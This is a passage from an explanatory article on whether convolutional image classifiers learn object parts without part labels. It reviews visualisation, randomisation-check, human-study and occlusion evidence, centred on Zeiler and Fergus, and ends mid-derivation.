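# Do convolutional networks learn object parts without part labels? What visualisation, occlusion and invariance tests show

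## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A convolutional network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into a label such as "dog". It learns to do this from a large number of photographs labelled with the name of the main object, not from rules written by its builders. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its labels agree with the human ones. Although nobody marks the dog's eyes or nose in these photographs, many researchers hold that the network learns to detect such parts because they help it recognise a dog.

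Zeiler and Fergus (2013) helped to spread the idea in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They visualised the image patterns that activate particular units in a trained network, and in one set they pointed out the "eyes and noses of dogs". The stock description is now that early layers detect edges, middle layers detect parts and late layers detect whole objects. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) still gives this as the expected behaviour of such a network.

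"The network has learned eyes and noses" can mean different things. It can mean that something inside the network responds to eyes, or that it responds in the same way to a pug's eyes and a collie's. It could also mean that the network represents the nose as being below the eyes, or that it relies on some of this when it classifies an image as a dog. Each reading needs its own evidence, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the network works.

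### How a convolutional network works

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for colour. The first layer holds a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. For an input $X$ with $C$ channels (three, for a colour image) and a filter $K$ that is $r$ pixels wide and high, the result at position $(u,v)$ is

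$$b + \sum_{i,j=1}^{r}\;\sum_{c=1}^{C} X_c[u+i,\,v+j]\;K_c[i,j],$$

where $b$ is a learned constant. The sum is large where the patch of image matches the pattern in the weights. A filter and its map of responses over the image together make up a unit; some papers call the same thing a filter, a channel or a neuron. Because the weights stay the same at every position, a pattern that excites a unit in the top left corner also excites it in the bottom right.

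Next, the network rectifies the responses by replacing every negative one with zero. In some layers it then applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood. Pooling shrinks the map and makes it less sensitive to exactly where in the neighbourhood the pattern lay. The next layer runs its own filters over these maps instead of over pixels, so its units respond to combinations of the earlier patterns. The last convolutional layer is followed by fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. In Zeiler and Fergus's network they receive 9,216 numbers, from 256 units with a 6 × 6 map each. A final step converts the output into a probability for each class.

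Training starts from the gap between those probabilities and the correct label. The algorithm works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error. The filters in the middle of the network receive no other training signal. If some of them end up responding to eyes, it is because doing so helped the network label images correctly. Zeiler and Fergus noted that the design has no explicit mechanism for matching a part in one image to the same part in another, and they raised it only as an "intriguing possibility" that networks do so implicitly.

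A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its response, and its size depends on the unit's layer. AlexNet, introduced in Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), is a useful example because much of the later evidence comes from it or its close relatives. *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, lists the filter sizes needed to calculate the field widths. A layer 1 response covers a width of 11 pixels, and neighbouring responses are 4 pixels apart. Pooling over three neighbours widens the field to 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels and doubles the spacing to 8. A layer 2 filter spans five pooled responses, so its field is 19 + 4 × 8 = 51 pixels wide. Repeating the calculation for later layers gives the widths that *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*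 (Long, Zhang and Darrell, 2014) lists for an input 227 pixels wide. The last column converts these widths to shares of the image's area.

| Layer | Filter width | Step between neighbouring responses, in input pixels | Receptive field width, in pixels | Share of the image's area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 11 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 51 | 5% |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 99 | 19% |
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 131 | 33% |
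| 5 | 3 | 16 | 163 | 52% |

A layer 1 unit's window is too small to contain a dog's eye unless the eye is tiny. At layer 5, a window that contains the eye will usually also contain the nose, an ear and some of the sofa, so a strong response does not by itself show which of these caused it. The window widths are upper limits, however. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that influence falls off from the centre of the window roughly as a bell curve, and that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction of it. A layer 5 unit may therefore respond to an area much smaller than its 163-pixel window.

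### Which labels are missing

Image collections differ in how much people have annotated them. A class label gives one name to the whole image, such as "dog". An object box adds a rectangle around the dog. Part labels mark the eye, the ear or the leg with a box, an outline or a single point. The claim is about networks trained without part labels. Papers that describe parts as emerging "without supervision" usually mean this, and their networks are still trained with class labels.

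The phrase also has a stricter use. In *Unsupervised Part Discovery from Contrastive Reconstruction*, Choudhury, Laina and colleagues (2021) set out to find parts with neither image-level nor part-level labels, although by default they started from networks that others had already trained on class labels. Some of the evidence, however, comes from networks trained with more than class labels. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) did their main analysis on a version of AlexNet trained further for object detection, the task of locating objects as well as naming them. Part labels would undermine the claim if they shaped the network's weights, but this study used them only to grade the network's units afterwards.

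Training on class labels can still lead a network to learn parts. The labels in Zeiler and Fergus's training set were finer than "dog". One of their test images, for example, is labelled "pomeranian". Telling a pomeranian from other small dogs plausibly requires information about muzzles and ears, so the network may learn to detect these parts without having labels for them.

Part labels are scarce because they are slow to make and people disagree about what to mark. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, called the job "genuinely ambiguous" and asked what the right parts of a sofa would be. Researchers still produce part labels as a separate kind of training material, as in *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (2026).

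### What a part is

No formal definition of "part" is universally accepted, as Choudhury and colleagues state. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues define semantic parts as regions of an object that people can interpret, such as a wheel or a leg. Most research on convolutional networks uses a similar definition, which depends on the words people have for these regions. Choudhury and colleagues draw on the psychologist James Gibson, for whom an object is something one could, at least in thought, pick up and move elsewhere, whereas a part belongs to the object and removing it breaks the object. Parts also recur across most members of a category, and their layout is constrained. Arms join the torso, for example, whereas a cup may stand anywhere on a table.

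Other criteria would divide objects into different parts. One could group regions that move together, share a colour or texture, or serve one function. A car door, for example, is a single part if grouped by motion, but its glass and metal are separate parts if grouped by appearance, which makes at least two.

This matters because most of the tests rely on a list of parts drawn up by people. A unit that fires on the lower half of a wheel and the strip of road beneath it would fail a test based on such a list, even if it fired on every car and helped the network recognise them all. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues consider the possibility that some filters respond to "parts" only in the sense of recurring patches that help to tell classes apart. A network that matches human parts poorly may therefore still have learned parts of another kind. But the usual claim is about parts such as eyes and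 wheels, so the human list is the right standard for testing it.

### Invariance and equivariance

Several tests change the image and record what happens inside the network. Let $x$ be a photograph of a car and $g$ the operation of shifting the whole picture 16 pixels to the right, wheel included. Write $f(x)$ for the responses of some layer. The layer is invariant to the shift if

$$f(gx) = f(x),$$

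so that the responses do not change at all and carry no trace of where the wheel now is. It is equivariant if

$$f(gx) = M_g f(x),$$

where $M_g$ is a fixed rule for changing the responses. The notation $M_g$ comes from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, who treat invariance as the special case in which $M_g$ leaves everything as it was. In layer 5 of AlexNet neighbouring responses lie 16 pixels apart, so the shift moves the wheel's response one cell to the right, and $M_g$ is simply "move every map one cell to the right". A shift of 5 pixels falls between cells and the rule holds only roughly. It also breaks down at the borders, where some of the picture drops out of view.

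Lenc and Vedaldi add two conditions to keep the definition from being trivial. The rule $M_g$ must be the same for every image, and it should be simple, for example linear. Without the simplicity condition, any layer whose responses allow the pixels to be reconstructed would meet the definition, however complicated the layer was, because $M_g$ could reconstruct the image, shift it and apply the layer again.

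Neither equivariance nor invariance is much evidence of learned parts on its own. Lenc and Vedaldi point out that, apart from border and sampling effects, any convolutional representation is equivariant to shifts. This includes the representations of an untrained network with random weights. An experimenter who shifts a wheel and sees the responses shift with it may have measured only an effect of the architecture, not something the network learned, so an untrained network is a useful control. Invariance is even easier to achieve, since a unit that outputs zero for every picture is invariant to everything. It is more informative when the unit keeps responding as the wheel moves but stops when the wheel is removed.

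Sliding a filter across an image does not produce equivariance to rotation or mirroring, so more of it must be learned in training. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) distinguishes two ways a network can acquire it. A single unit may become invariant, or a group of units may exchange responses. For example, a unit for left-facing dog heads and another for right-facing ones may swap responses when a photograph is mirrored. But $g$ still acts on the whole image, whereas questions about parts mostly concern local changes, such as replacing one car's wheel with another's or moving the wheel while the car stays put.

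### Four claims in one

*Part selectivity* means that a unit, or a small group of units, responds to one part and seldom to anything else. The definition includes groups because one filter often fails to cover all the ways a part can look. A unit that fires on every eye, and also on buttons and wheel nuts, is a detector of small dark discs. Evidence for selectivity therefore has to include images without the part and a count of how often the unit fires on them. A gallery of the unit's strongest responses cannot provide that count.

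Because of that same variety, a network can be selective for a part without showing *part correspondence*, which means encoding the same part in a similar way in different images. For example, one unit might fire only on dark eyes in pale fur and another only on pale eyes in dark fur. Both are selective for eyes, but the layer's responses to a husky's eyes and a Labrador's might have nothing in common that identifies them as the same part. To show correspondence, an experimenter has to compare the effect of one part across several images, and compare that with the effect of arbitrary regions.

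*Part structure* means that the network encodes how the parts are arranged as well as which ones are present. A network could have units that reliably detect eyes, noses and ears on every dog, but then keep only each unit's strongest response anywhere in the image. Moving the nose above the eyes would leave its output unchanged. Such a bag of part detectors has selectivity and correspondence but no structure. The convolutional maps do preserve position, so the arrangement can be recovered by comparing the eye map with the nose map. Testing whether a later response depends on that arrangement requires an experiment that rearranges the parts without removing any.

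High accuracy cannot replace that experiment. Before deep networks became dominant, computer vision had both models with an explicit arrangement of parts and "bag-of-features" models that ignored arrangement. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues advocated explicit arrangement, but conceded in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* that the simpler models often performed better on difficult datasets.

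*Use* means that the network's answer depends on the part information. A layer could encode that the nose sits below the eyes without this affecting the "dog" output, perhaps because the texture of fur is enough. Zeiler and Fergus report a related mismatch in a photograph of a car, where the strongest unit in layer 5 responded to text on the bodywork but the classifier's answer depended most on the wheel. The text unit may still have affected the answer, but the example shows that the strongest response need not be the one that matters most. Showing use requires intervening, for example by covering the part or switching off the unit, and measuring the output.

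A network can also use a part without having any unit selective for it. If covering the wheel lowers the probability of "car", that region of the image affects the classification, but the information may be spread across dozens of units that each respond to a mixture of things.

### Models with parts built in

For comparison, it helps to see a model in which the arrangement of parts is there by design. A deformable part model, the kind of detector that Felzenszwalb and colleagues built, has a coarse root filter for the whole object and several finer part filters, eight in their experiments. Each part has a preferred position relative to the root and a cost for straying from it, which acts like a spring. With the root at position $p_0$, the score is

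$$F_0\cdot\phi(p_0) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{p_i}\big[F_i\cdot\phi(p_i) - d_i\cdot\psi(p_i,p_0)\big] + b.$$

Here $\phi(p)$ describes the image patch at $p$, $F_i$ is a filter, and $\psi$ collects the part's horizontal and vertical displacements and their squares, which the weights $d_i$ turn into a penalty. For each part, the model searches for the placement that best balances a good match to the filter against a small displacement penalty. The model stores the expected position of each part, such as the nose in a face, as explicit numbers that anyone can look up.

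The deformable part model learns its parts without part labels. Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained it using only boxes around whole objects and treated the part positions as unknowns. The algorithm finds the best part placements for the current filters, refits the filters to those placements, and repeats. It initially places parts where the root filter has the most energy, so they may not match parts that people have names for. Later models also represent the arrangement of parts explicitly, but in other ways. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a convolutional detector that adjusts the positions of its parts, also without part annotation. Capsule networks, a more recent family discussed in *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025), store a description of each part and the geometric transformation that relates it to the whole.

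An ordinary convolutional network has no such slots, but its filters could do the same job. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) rewrote each step of a deformable part model as a step in a convolutional network. They put the preferred positions into an "object geometry" filter, which has one channel for the root and one for each part. Each channel is all zeros except for a single 1 at the spot where that part belongs. Sliding this filter over the score maps adds up the evidence for each part from the right place. Convolutional weights can therefore represent an arrangement of parts, but experiments are needed to test whether training on class labels ever produces such weights.

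Girshick and colleagues also ran a deformable part model on the layer 5 responses of an AlexNet-style network trained only on class labels. Adding four explicit parts to a version with just a root filter raised mean average precision, a standard score for detectors, by 0.9 percentage points on a benchmark of 20 object classes, with gains in 16 of them. The gain may be small because layer 5, with its 163-pixel windows, already provided most of the information that explicit parts could add, or because the arrangement of parts matters little for finding these objects.

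## Pictures of what units respond to

Zeiler and Fergus's main evidence for learned parts was a set of pictures of what excites particular units. Such a picture is easy to make for layer 1, because the filter's weights apply directly to pixels and can be printed as a small image. Many of these images look like edges. A layer 4 filter applies to the maps of layer 3, so a print of its weights would mean nothing to a viewer. Researchers instead trace a response to a particular photograph back to the pixels that produced it, or compute a new image that excites the unit as strongly as possible.

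### The deconvnet, step by step

Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvnet to trace units' responses back to the input image. It runs a trained network in reverse, using the network's existing filters without further training. For example, it can help explain why a layer 4 unit responds strongly to a photograph of a dog.

1. Run the photograph forward through the network. At every max pooling step, record which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
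2. Keep the one response of interest and set every other response in layer 4 to zero.
3. Wherever the network pooled on the way up, unpool on the way down. If a neighbourhood held 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4, the network kept the 0.9. The value now coming down goes to the position where the 0.9 was, and the other three positions get zero.
4. Rectify, as on the way up. The forward maps contain no negative values, so Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that their reconstructions should contain none either.
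5. Filter with the transposed weights, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally. On the way up, the filter summed a patch into one number. The transposed filter spreads one number back over a patch, in the pattern of the weights.
6. Repeat for each layer below until the pixels are reached.

Most of this is the same calculation that training uses to find out how each weight contributed to an error, except that it ends at the pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) showed that the deconvnet differs from an ordinary gradient (how much the response would change if each pixel changed slightly) only at the rectification step. Let $y$ be the number that entered the rectifier on the way up and $R$ the number that arrives from above on the way down. Then the two methods pass on

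$$\text{gradient: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(y>0), \qquad \text{deconvnet: } R\cdot\mathbf{1}(R>0),$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the condition on $y$, and reported in a footnote that the pictures came out much less clear. They preferred their rule because of how the results looked, and later critics concentrated on this step.

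### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Their network closely resembled AlexNet and was trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, which span 1,000 classes. For each of a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest responses across ImageNet's validation images, which they had not used for training. They projected each response down to pixels separately and showed the result beside the patch of photograph that produced it.

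The layer 2 units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. In layer 3 the pictures showed textures, such as mesh patterns, and text. The layer 4 units were more class-specific. One unit's nine pictures were all dog faces, and another's were birds' legs. In layer 5 the pictures showed entire objects in various poses, including keyboards and dogs. The pictures for the upper layers took shape only after 40 to 50 passes through the training set, while those for the lower layers settled within a few.

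The nine photograph patches for one layer 5 unit seemed to have little in common because their foreground objects differed. The projections showed grass, so the unit was responding to the grass in the background. Someone who had seen only the photographs might have given up on interpreting the unit or guessed at some shared property of the objects.

The birds' legs are the clearest example of a part that people have a name for. The "eyes and noses" are less clear because they come from the dog-face unit, whose projections emphasise those regions. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, a layer 4 unit responds to a window 107 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image, which is large enough to contain a whole face in many photographs. A unit that responds to eyes, to noses or to furry ovals with dark spots could therefore produce the same nine dog faces.

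The pictures also show only nine responses per unit. A layer 4 map has 13 × 13 positions, so 50,000 validation images give about 8.5 million responses per unit, of which nine is roughly one in a million. A unit could respond most strongly to dog faces and almost as strongly to wheel hubs, and the hubs would never appear. The pictures therefore don't establish whether units are selective for parts, but people attribute more parts to units when they see only the top responses.

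Zeiler and Fergus noted a different shortcoming: the method shows a single activation, not the joint activity of a layer. If a network spreads information about a dog's nose over many units, pictures of the individual units may all look muddled. The pictures can therefore miss parts the network has learned, as well as suggest parts it has not.

### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

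The switches come from the photograph rather than the unit. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged this, writing that a reconstruction resembles a small piece of the original image. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) went further, stating that the switches make the deconvnet depend on a particular image, so it does not directly show learned features. In *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016), Mahendran and Vedaldi found a simple way to test how much this matters.

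They treated the reversed network as a function of a selector, which picks the unit to visualise, and the information saved during the forward pass, such as the switches. If the picture describes the unit, changing the selector should change the picture. They ran AlexNet on a photograph of a house, held the saved information fixed, and tried three selectors: the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units. The pictures barely differed, and they differed even less at deeper layers.

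Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the switches, which record where responses occurred but not how strong they were, to the phase of a sound or image wave, which records where the peaks fall but not how high they are. The outlines of a photographed scene survive if one scrambles the heights of the photograph's component waves but keeps their phases. They found that it was rectifying on the way down that brought out the edges. Some edges remained recognisable even when they dropped the switches and put every value in the centre of its neighbourhood, as long as they combined both rectification rules.

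Zeiler and Fergus chose the nine dog photographs because the unit responded strongly to them, so the photographs are evidence about the unit even without the projections. If the projections mostly redraw the edges in each patch, their crisp eyes and noses add little beyond the fact that the unit responds to photographs of dogs. A neighbouring unit might have produced much the same faces from the same photographs.

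The grass unit is a reason not to dismiss the projections altogether, because a method that only copied its input would have drawn the foreground objects too. Mahendran and Vedaldi also ran their selector test on the output of the last pooling layer and on the final layer, not on layer 4, where the dog faces and birds' legs were. Their result is therefore strong for deep units but only suggestive for the middle of the network. They used a standard AlexNet because they could not get a copy of Zeiler and Fergus's version, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the published ones.

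Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out how a recognisable picture can come from a network that has learned nothing. Take an image patch $y$ and a filter $w$ whose weights are random draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. About half of all such filters give a positive response to the patch. Those that do are, on average, tilted slightly towards it, and in every other direction they are as likely to point one way as the other. Averaging over many filters therefore cancels everything except the patch:

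$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,w\,\mathbf{1}(w^{\top}y>0)\,\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The right-hand side is the patch, rescaled. Any method that adds up the filters that responded, with positive weights, will therefore reconstruct the patch. In the deconvnet, rectification on the way back to the image makes the weights positive. Max pooling mostly limits the sum to filters that responded, because its switches mostly point to positions where the filter's response was positive. Small filters also help, since a small patch takes fewer random filters to reconstruct than a large one.

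The theory predicts that, for a random network, the deconvnet should return noise without max pooling and the photograph with it. Nie and colleagues confirmed this by showing a photograph of a tabby cat to a three-layer network with 256 random filters. The deconvnet also recovered the fine detail of the cat from VGG-16 with random weights, a much deeper network than AlexNet.

After training, VGG-16's deconvnet pictures showed only some patches of the photograph, because trained filters don't respond to patches that lack the patterns they match, such as edges. But which patches survived hardly depended on the class output the researchers chose. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they picked two class outputs at random and measured the distance between the two resulting pictures. In both the random and the trained network, this distance was far smaller for the deconvnet than for the plain gradient.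 When they altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network labelled it "busby" (a tall fur hat), the deconvnet picture barely changed.

These tests started from class outputs, at the top of the network. The explanation for trained networks relies on the units of the first fully connected layer having similar distributions of weights, and a layer 4 unit lies below that layer. So the finding that the choice of class hardly matters may not extend to the choice between two middle-layer units. The experiments with random weights are more damaging, because if an untrained network can yield a recognisable cat, recognisable eyes in a deconvnet picture do not by themselves show that the network has learned about eyes.

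### Randomisation checks

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of control into a general test for methods that highlight the important pixels in an image. The first check replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compares the pictures before and after. The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them until it gets more than 95% of the training set right. This network can only have memorised the labels, because shuffling removes any relation between image and label. A method that gives the same picture in either case cannot be explaining what the original network learned.

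Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation rather than the deconvnet. Guided backpropagation is a close relative that applies both rectification conditions, the one on $y$ and the one on $R$. When they randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 stages, the guided backpropagation pictures showed no change at any stage, while the plain gradient did change. With shuffled labels, the guided pictures changed visibly but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them. The researchers also found that an edge detector, a standard image filter that involves no network, produced strikingly similar pictures.

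*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the result depends on the images. When a photograph contains one prominent object, a good method and a bad one may both highlight it, because there is little else to highlight. The paper used composite images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images. It highlighted the relevant object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The method therefore does not fail the check on every kind of image, but Zeiler and Fergus's close-up dog faces are much more like the images on which it failed than like the composites.

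### Pictures made by optimisation

The other approach avoids the photograph altogether. It starts from an image of random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the unit's response rises. If $a(x)$ is the response of a unit to image $x$, the result is an image that roughly maximises

$$a(x)-\lambda\,P(x),$$

where $P(x)$ is a penalty for looking unlike a natural image and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. People usually reserve the term "feature visualisation" for these synthetic images. Mahendran and Vedaldi noted that their criticism of the deconvnet does not apply here, because no carefully chosen photograph supplies the structure.

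It is hard to separate a dog's eye from its face in photographs, but an optimised image could show an eye on its own if the eye alone drives the unit. Without the penalty, the images look like noise. But people choose the penalty, so some of what a viewer recognises may come from it instead of the network. The images also show only what produces a unit's strongest response, so a pattern that raises the response to 70% of its maximum may never appear.

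In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether optimised images help people predict what a unit will respond to. They took units from many layers of Inception V1 and made the images with a popular method published by Chris Olah and colleagues in 2017. Participants saw images that excited a unit strongly and images that excited it weakly, then picked which of two new photographs would also excite it. With the optimised images, they were right 82% of the time (chance was 50%). With the simple baseline, ordinary photographs that excite the same unit, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

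The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 others gave the same ordering, with 72% for optimised images and 91% for photographs. Expertise made no significant difference. Using units that looked especially interpretable instead of random ones also helped little, which weakens the common suspicion that published galleries are unrepresentative. Borowski and colleagues also had the impression that the units people found easy involved clear object parts or shapes, but they did not measure this.

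An accuracy of 82% shows that the optimised images carry information about the units, but not that people can tell an eye detector from a dog-face detector. The two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range, so one might contain a dog and the other a lorry. Someone would then choose correctly whether they thought the unit detected eyes or dog faces.

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a harder task that comes closer to testing this distinction. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed one square where it reduced the unit's response most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy excited the unit more. If the photograph shows a dog, for example, someone who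 knows that the unit responds to the dog's head, and not to the grass or the tail, should find this easy.

The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them only one kind of guide. People were right about 67% of the time with optimised images and 60% with no guide, presumably because the square covering the main object is usually the more harmful one. Photographs, mixtures of photographs and optimised images, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the crucial patch all gave 66% to 67%. Any guide was better than none, but optimised images had no measurable advantage over photographs, even though isolating the cause should have helped in this task.

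The study averaged over many kinds of units, and a square that size may cover both an eye and a nose, so some optimised images may still isolate a part. But the results count against the general practice of inferring from such an image that a unit responds to the eye rather than the face around it.

Newer methods make better-looking images, and the evidence on how well people can use them is more favourable in some respects. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used Zimmermann and colleagues' covering task to test MACO, a newer optimisation method, with 174 participants. The visualisation method significantly affected how often people answered correctly. But the units came from the output layer, where each unit stands for a class, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise a part detector in the middle of a network.

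*VITAL* (2025) included inner units in its study of 58 people. Participants judged how well an optimised image matched a given word and how well it matched photographs that strongly excite the unit, and they described images in their own words. The paper reports an advantage of more than 0.2 in median similarity score for its own method. Only the photograph comparison concerns inner units, and an image can match the photographs perfectly while still showing an eye together with the rest of the face, as they do.

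### Can an optimised image be wrong about its unit?

An optimised image can mislead even people who read it correctly. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network can be built so that a unit's optimised image has nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. They inserted a small circuit into Inception V1, including a unit that distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during optimisation, with 99.49% accuracy. The circuit passes on the response of a feather unit when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut unit when it is an artificial image. As a result, the combined unit responds to feathers in every practical use, but its optimised image shows a doughnut.

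After the researchers had done this to the whole last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method needs no classifier. Optimised images excite units far more than any photograph does, so this method adds units that stay inactive until excitation reaches that level. The researchers used it to give all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another standard network, nearly the same optimised image without changing the network's accuracy.

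Nobody plants such circuits in the networks that researchers usually study, so the manipulation shows only what is possible. Geirhos and colleagues therefore checked ordinary networks too, and found that optimised images travel through them along largely different paths from photographs. Two photographs of cats should excite many of the same units, because cats share features such as paws. An optimised "cat" image should excite those units as well if it explains how the network recognises cats. A unit in the middle of the network might therefore have an optimised image full of eyes and still respond, in photographs, to something the image does not reveal. They also proved that nobody can guarantee such images are reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network. They still called the images a useful tool for studying what layers encode.

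### Forming hypotheses and testing them

In 2020 Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos made a broader complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. As Borowski and colleagues summarise it, research of this kind relies too much on intuition and does too little to test hypotheses that could turn out to be false. For example, saying that the dog-face unit "detects dogs' eyes" could mean that eyes excite it more than anything else does, or only that they are one of several things that excite it. A viewer who has seen nine dog faces can agree with either reading without saying what would count against it. A test could disprove a more specific claim, such as that the unit responds to at least 90% of dogs' eyes and to fewer than 1% of patches without one. Adebayo and colleagues similarly warn that viewers who already have an explanation in mind may see highlighted edges as confirming it.

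Defenders of these pictures reply that looking at them is a good way to find hypotheses. Borowski and colleagues count Olah among those who favour a "natural science" approach, in which researchers study one network at length and make empirical claims that stand until something refutes them. On this view, a picture of a dog's face is a reason to study the unit further, but it is not enough to establish what the unit detects.

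In the same study, Zeiler and Fergus visualised the first two layers of AlexNet and found that layer 1 had few filters for patterns of medium fineness. Layer 2 contained artefacts, which they blamed on the large 4-pixel steps between filter positions in layer 1. They reduced the step to 2 pixels and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7. The new pictures looked cleaner, and the share of validation images for which the right label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% to 16.5%. Because they made both changes at once, the result does not show which defect mattered more. But it did test their inference from the pictures that something was wrong with the network, since the error rate might not have fallen.

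The "eyes and noses of dogs" were not tested in a comparable way. To validate their pictures, Zeiler and Fergus covered the corresponding region in a few photographs and saw a unit's activity fall. This confirms where in the photograph the response comes from, but it does not show whether the unit would respond to an eye anywhere else.

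## Covering parts of the image

One can test whether a network depends on a dog's eye by hiding the eye and seeing what changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this kind of test in two experiments. In the first, a test of use, they slid a grey square over three photographs to see which regions the classification depended on. In the second, a test of part correspondence, they covered the same part of the face in five photographs of dogs and checked whether the network's responses changed in the same way each time.

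### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They placed a grey square over part of the photograph, ran the network, and repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered every part of the photograph. At each position they recorded the most probable label, the probability of the correct class, and the total response of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. Plotting any of these values against the position of the square gives an occlusion sensitivity map.

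*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for scoring regions of an input, writes the importance of a patch $p$ as

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(\mathcal{P}_p(x)),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for the photograph $x$ and $\mathcal{P}_p(x)$ is the same photograph with the patch replaced, here by grey. If covering a face lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9 to 0.2, the face scores 0.7.

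The first photograph shows a pomeranian with a tennis ball. The strongest layer 5 unit responded to the dog's face. When the square covered the face, the unit's response and the probability of "pomeranian" both fell. The top label remained "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square hid the face and left the ball visible.

The probabilities of all the classes must add up to 1, which helps to explain the switch. Suppose the evidence has weight 8 for "pomeranian", 1 for "tennis ball" and 1 for everything else. "Pomeranian" then has a probability of 8/10, or 0.8. If covering the face cuts the dog's weight to 0.5, "pomeranian" falls to 0.2 and "tennis ball" rises to 0.4, although the evidence for the ball hasn't changed. Covering the ball instead would raise "pomeranian" to 8/9, so the ball's region would have a negative score. A map of probabilities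 therefore depends on the rest of the picture as well as the object.

The second photograph is the car with text on its bodywork. The strongest layer 5 unit responded most to the text, but the classifier depended most on the wheel. The correct label for this photograph was "car wheel", so it is no surprise that covering the wheel lowered the score for that label the most. This makes the photograph a poor example of a network recognising a car by one of its parts, although people often take it as one. At some positions of the square, the top label changed to "racer", "cab" or "police van". If those positions hid the wheel, as seems likely, the network could still recognise a vehicle without it.

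The third photograph contains an Afghan hound and several other objects. The strongest unit in layer 5 responded to faces, while the probability of "Afghan hound" depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus explained that the two differ because the classifier uses many units. As the square moved, the top label changed to other breeds, such as "Irish setter", and to "mortarboard" and "academic gown". The last two labels suggest that the faces belonged to people in graduation dress.

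Zeiler and Fergus concluded that their network is "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and does not rely only on the broad scene. The three photographs support this, since covering the face would not have affected a network that recognised pomeranians by the carpets they sit on. However, these are only three examples, and Zeiler and Fergus did not report how often other photographs gave the same result. Later researchers blacked out annotated parts in a much larger set of photographs.

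The maps also do not show that the network encodes the face as a part, since many units that each respond to small patches of fur could produce the same drop. In the pomeranian photograph, the square hid the face, so the result cannot show which of the eyes, the nose and the outline of the head mattered. A smaller square could in principle test these separately, but *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of such methods for medical images, warns that small masks amplify noise and give unstable estimates, while large ones may remove several features at once. It recommends repeating the test with masks of several sizes.

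### Covering the same part in five dogs

In the second experiment, Zeiler and Fergus examined the network's internal activity instead of its answer. They randomly chose five photographs of dogs facing the camera. They covered the left eye in all five, then the right eye, then the nose, and then random regions of the dog as a baseline.

For photograph $i$ and layer $l$, let $x_i^l$ be the list of all responses in the layer and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the same list after covering the part. The difference vector is

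$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l .$$

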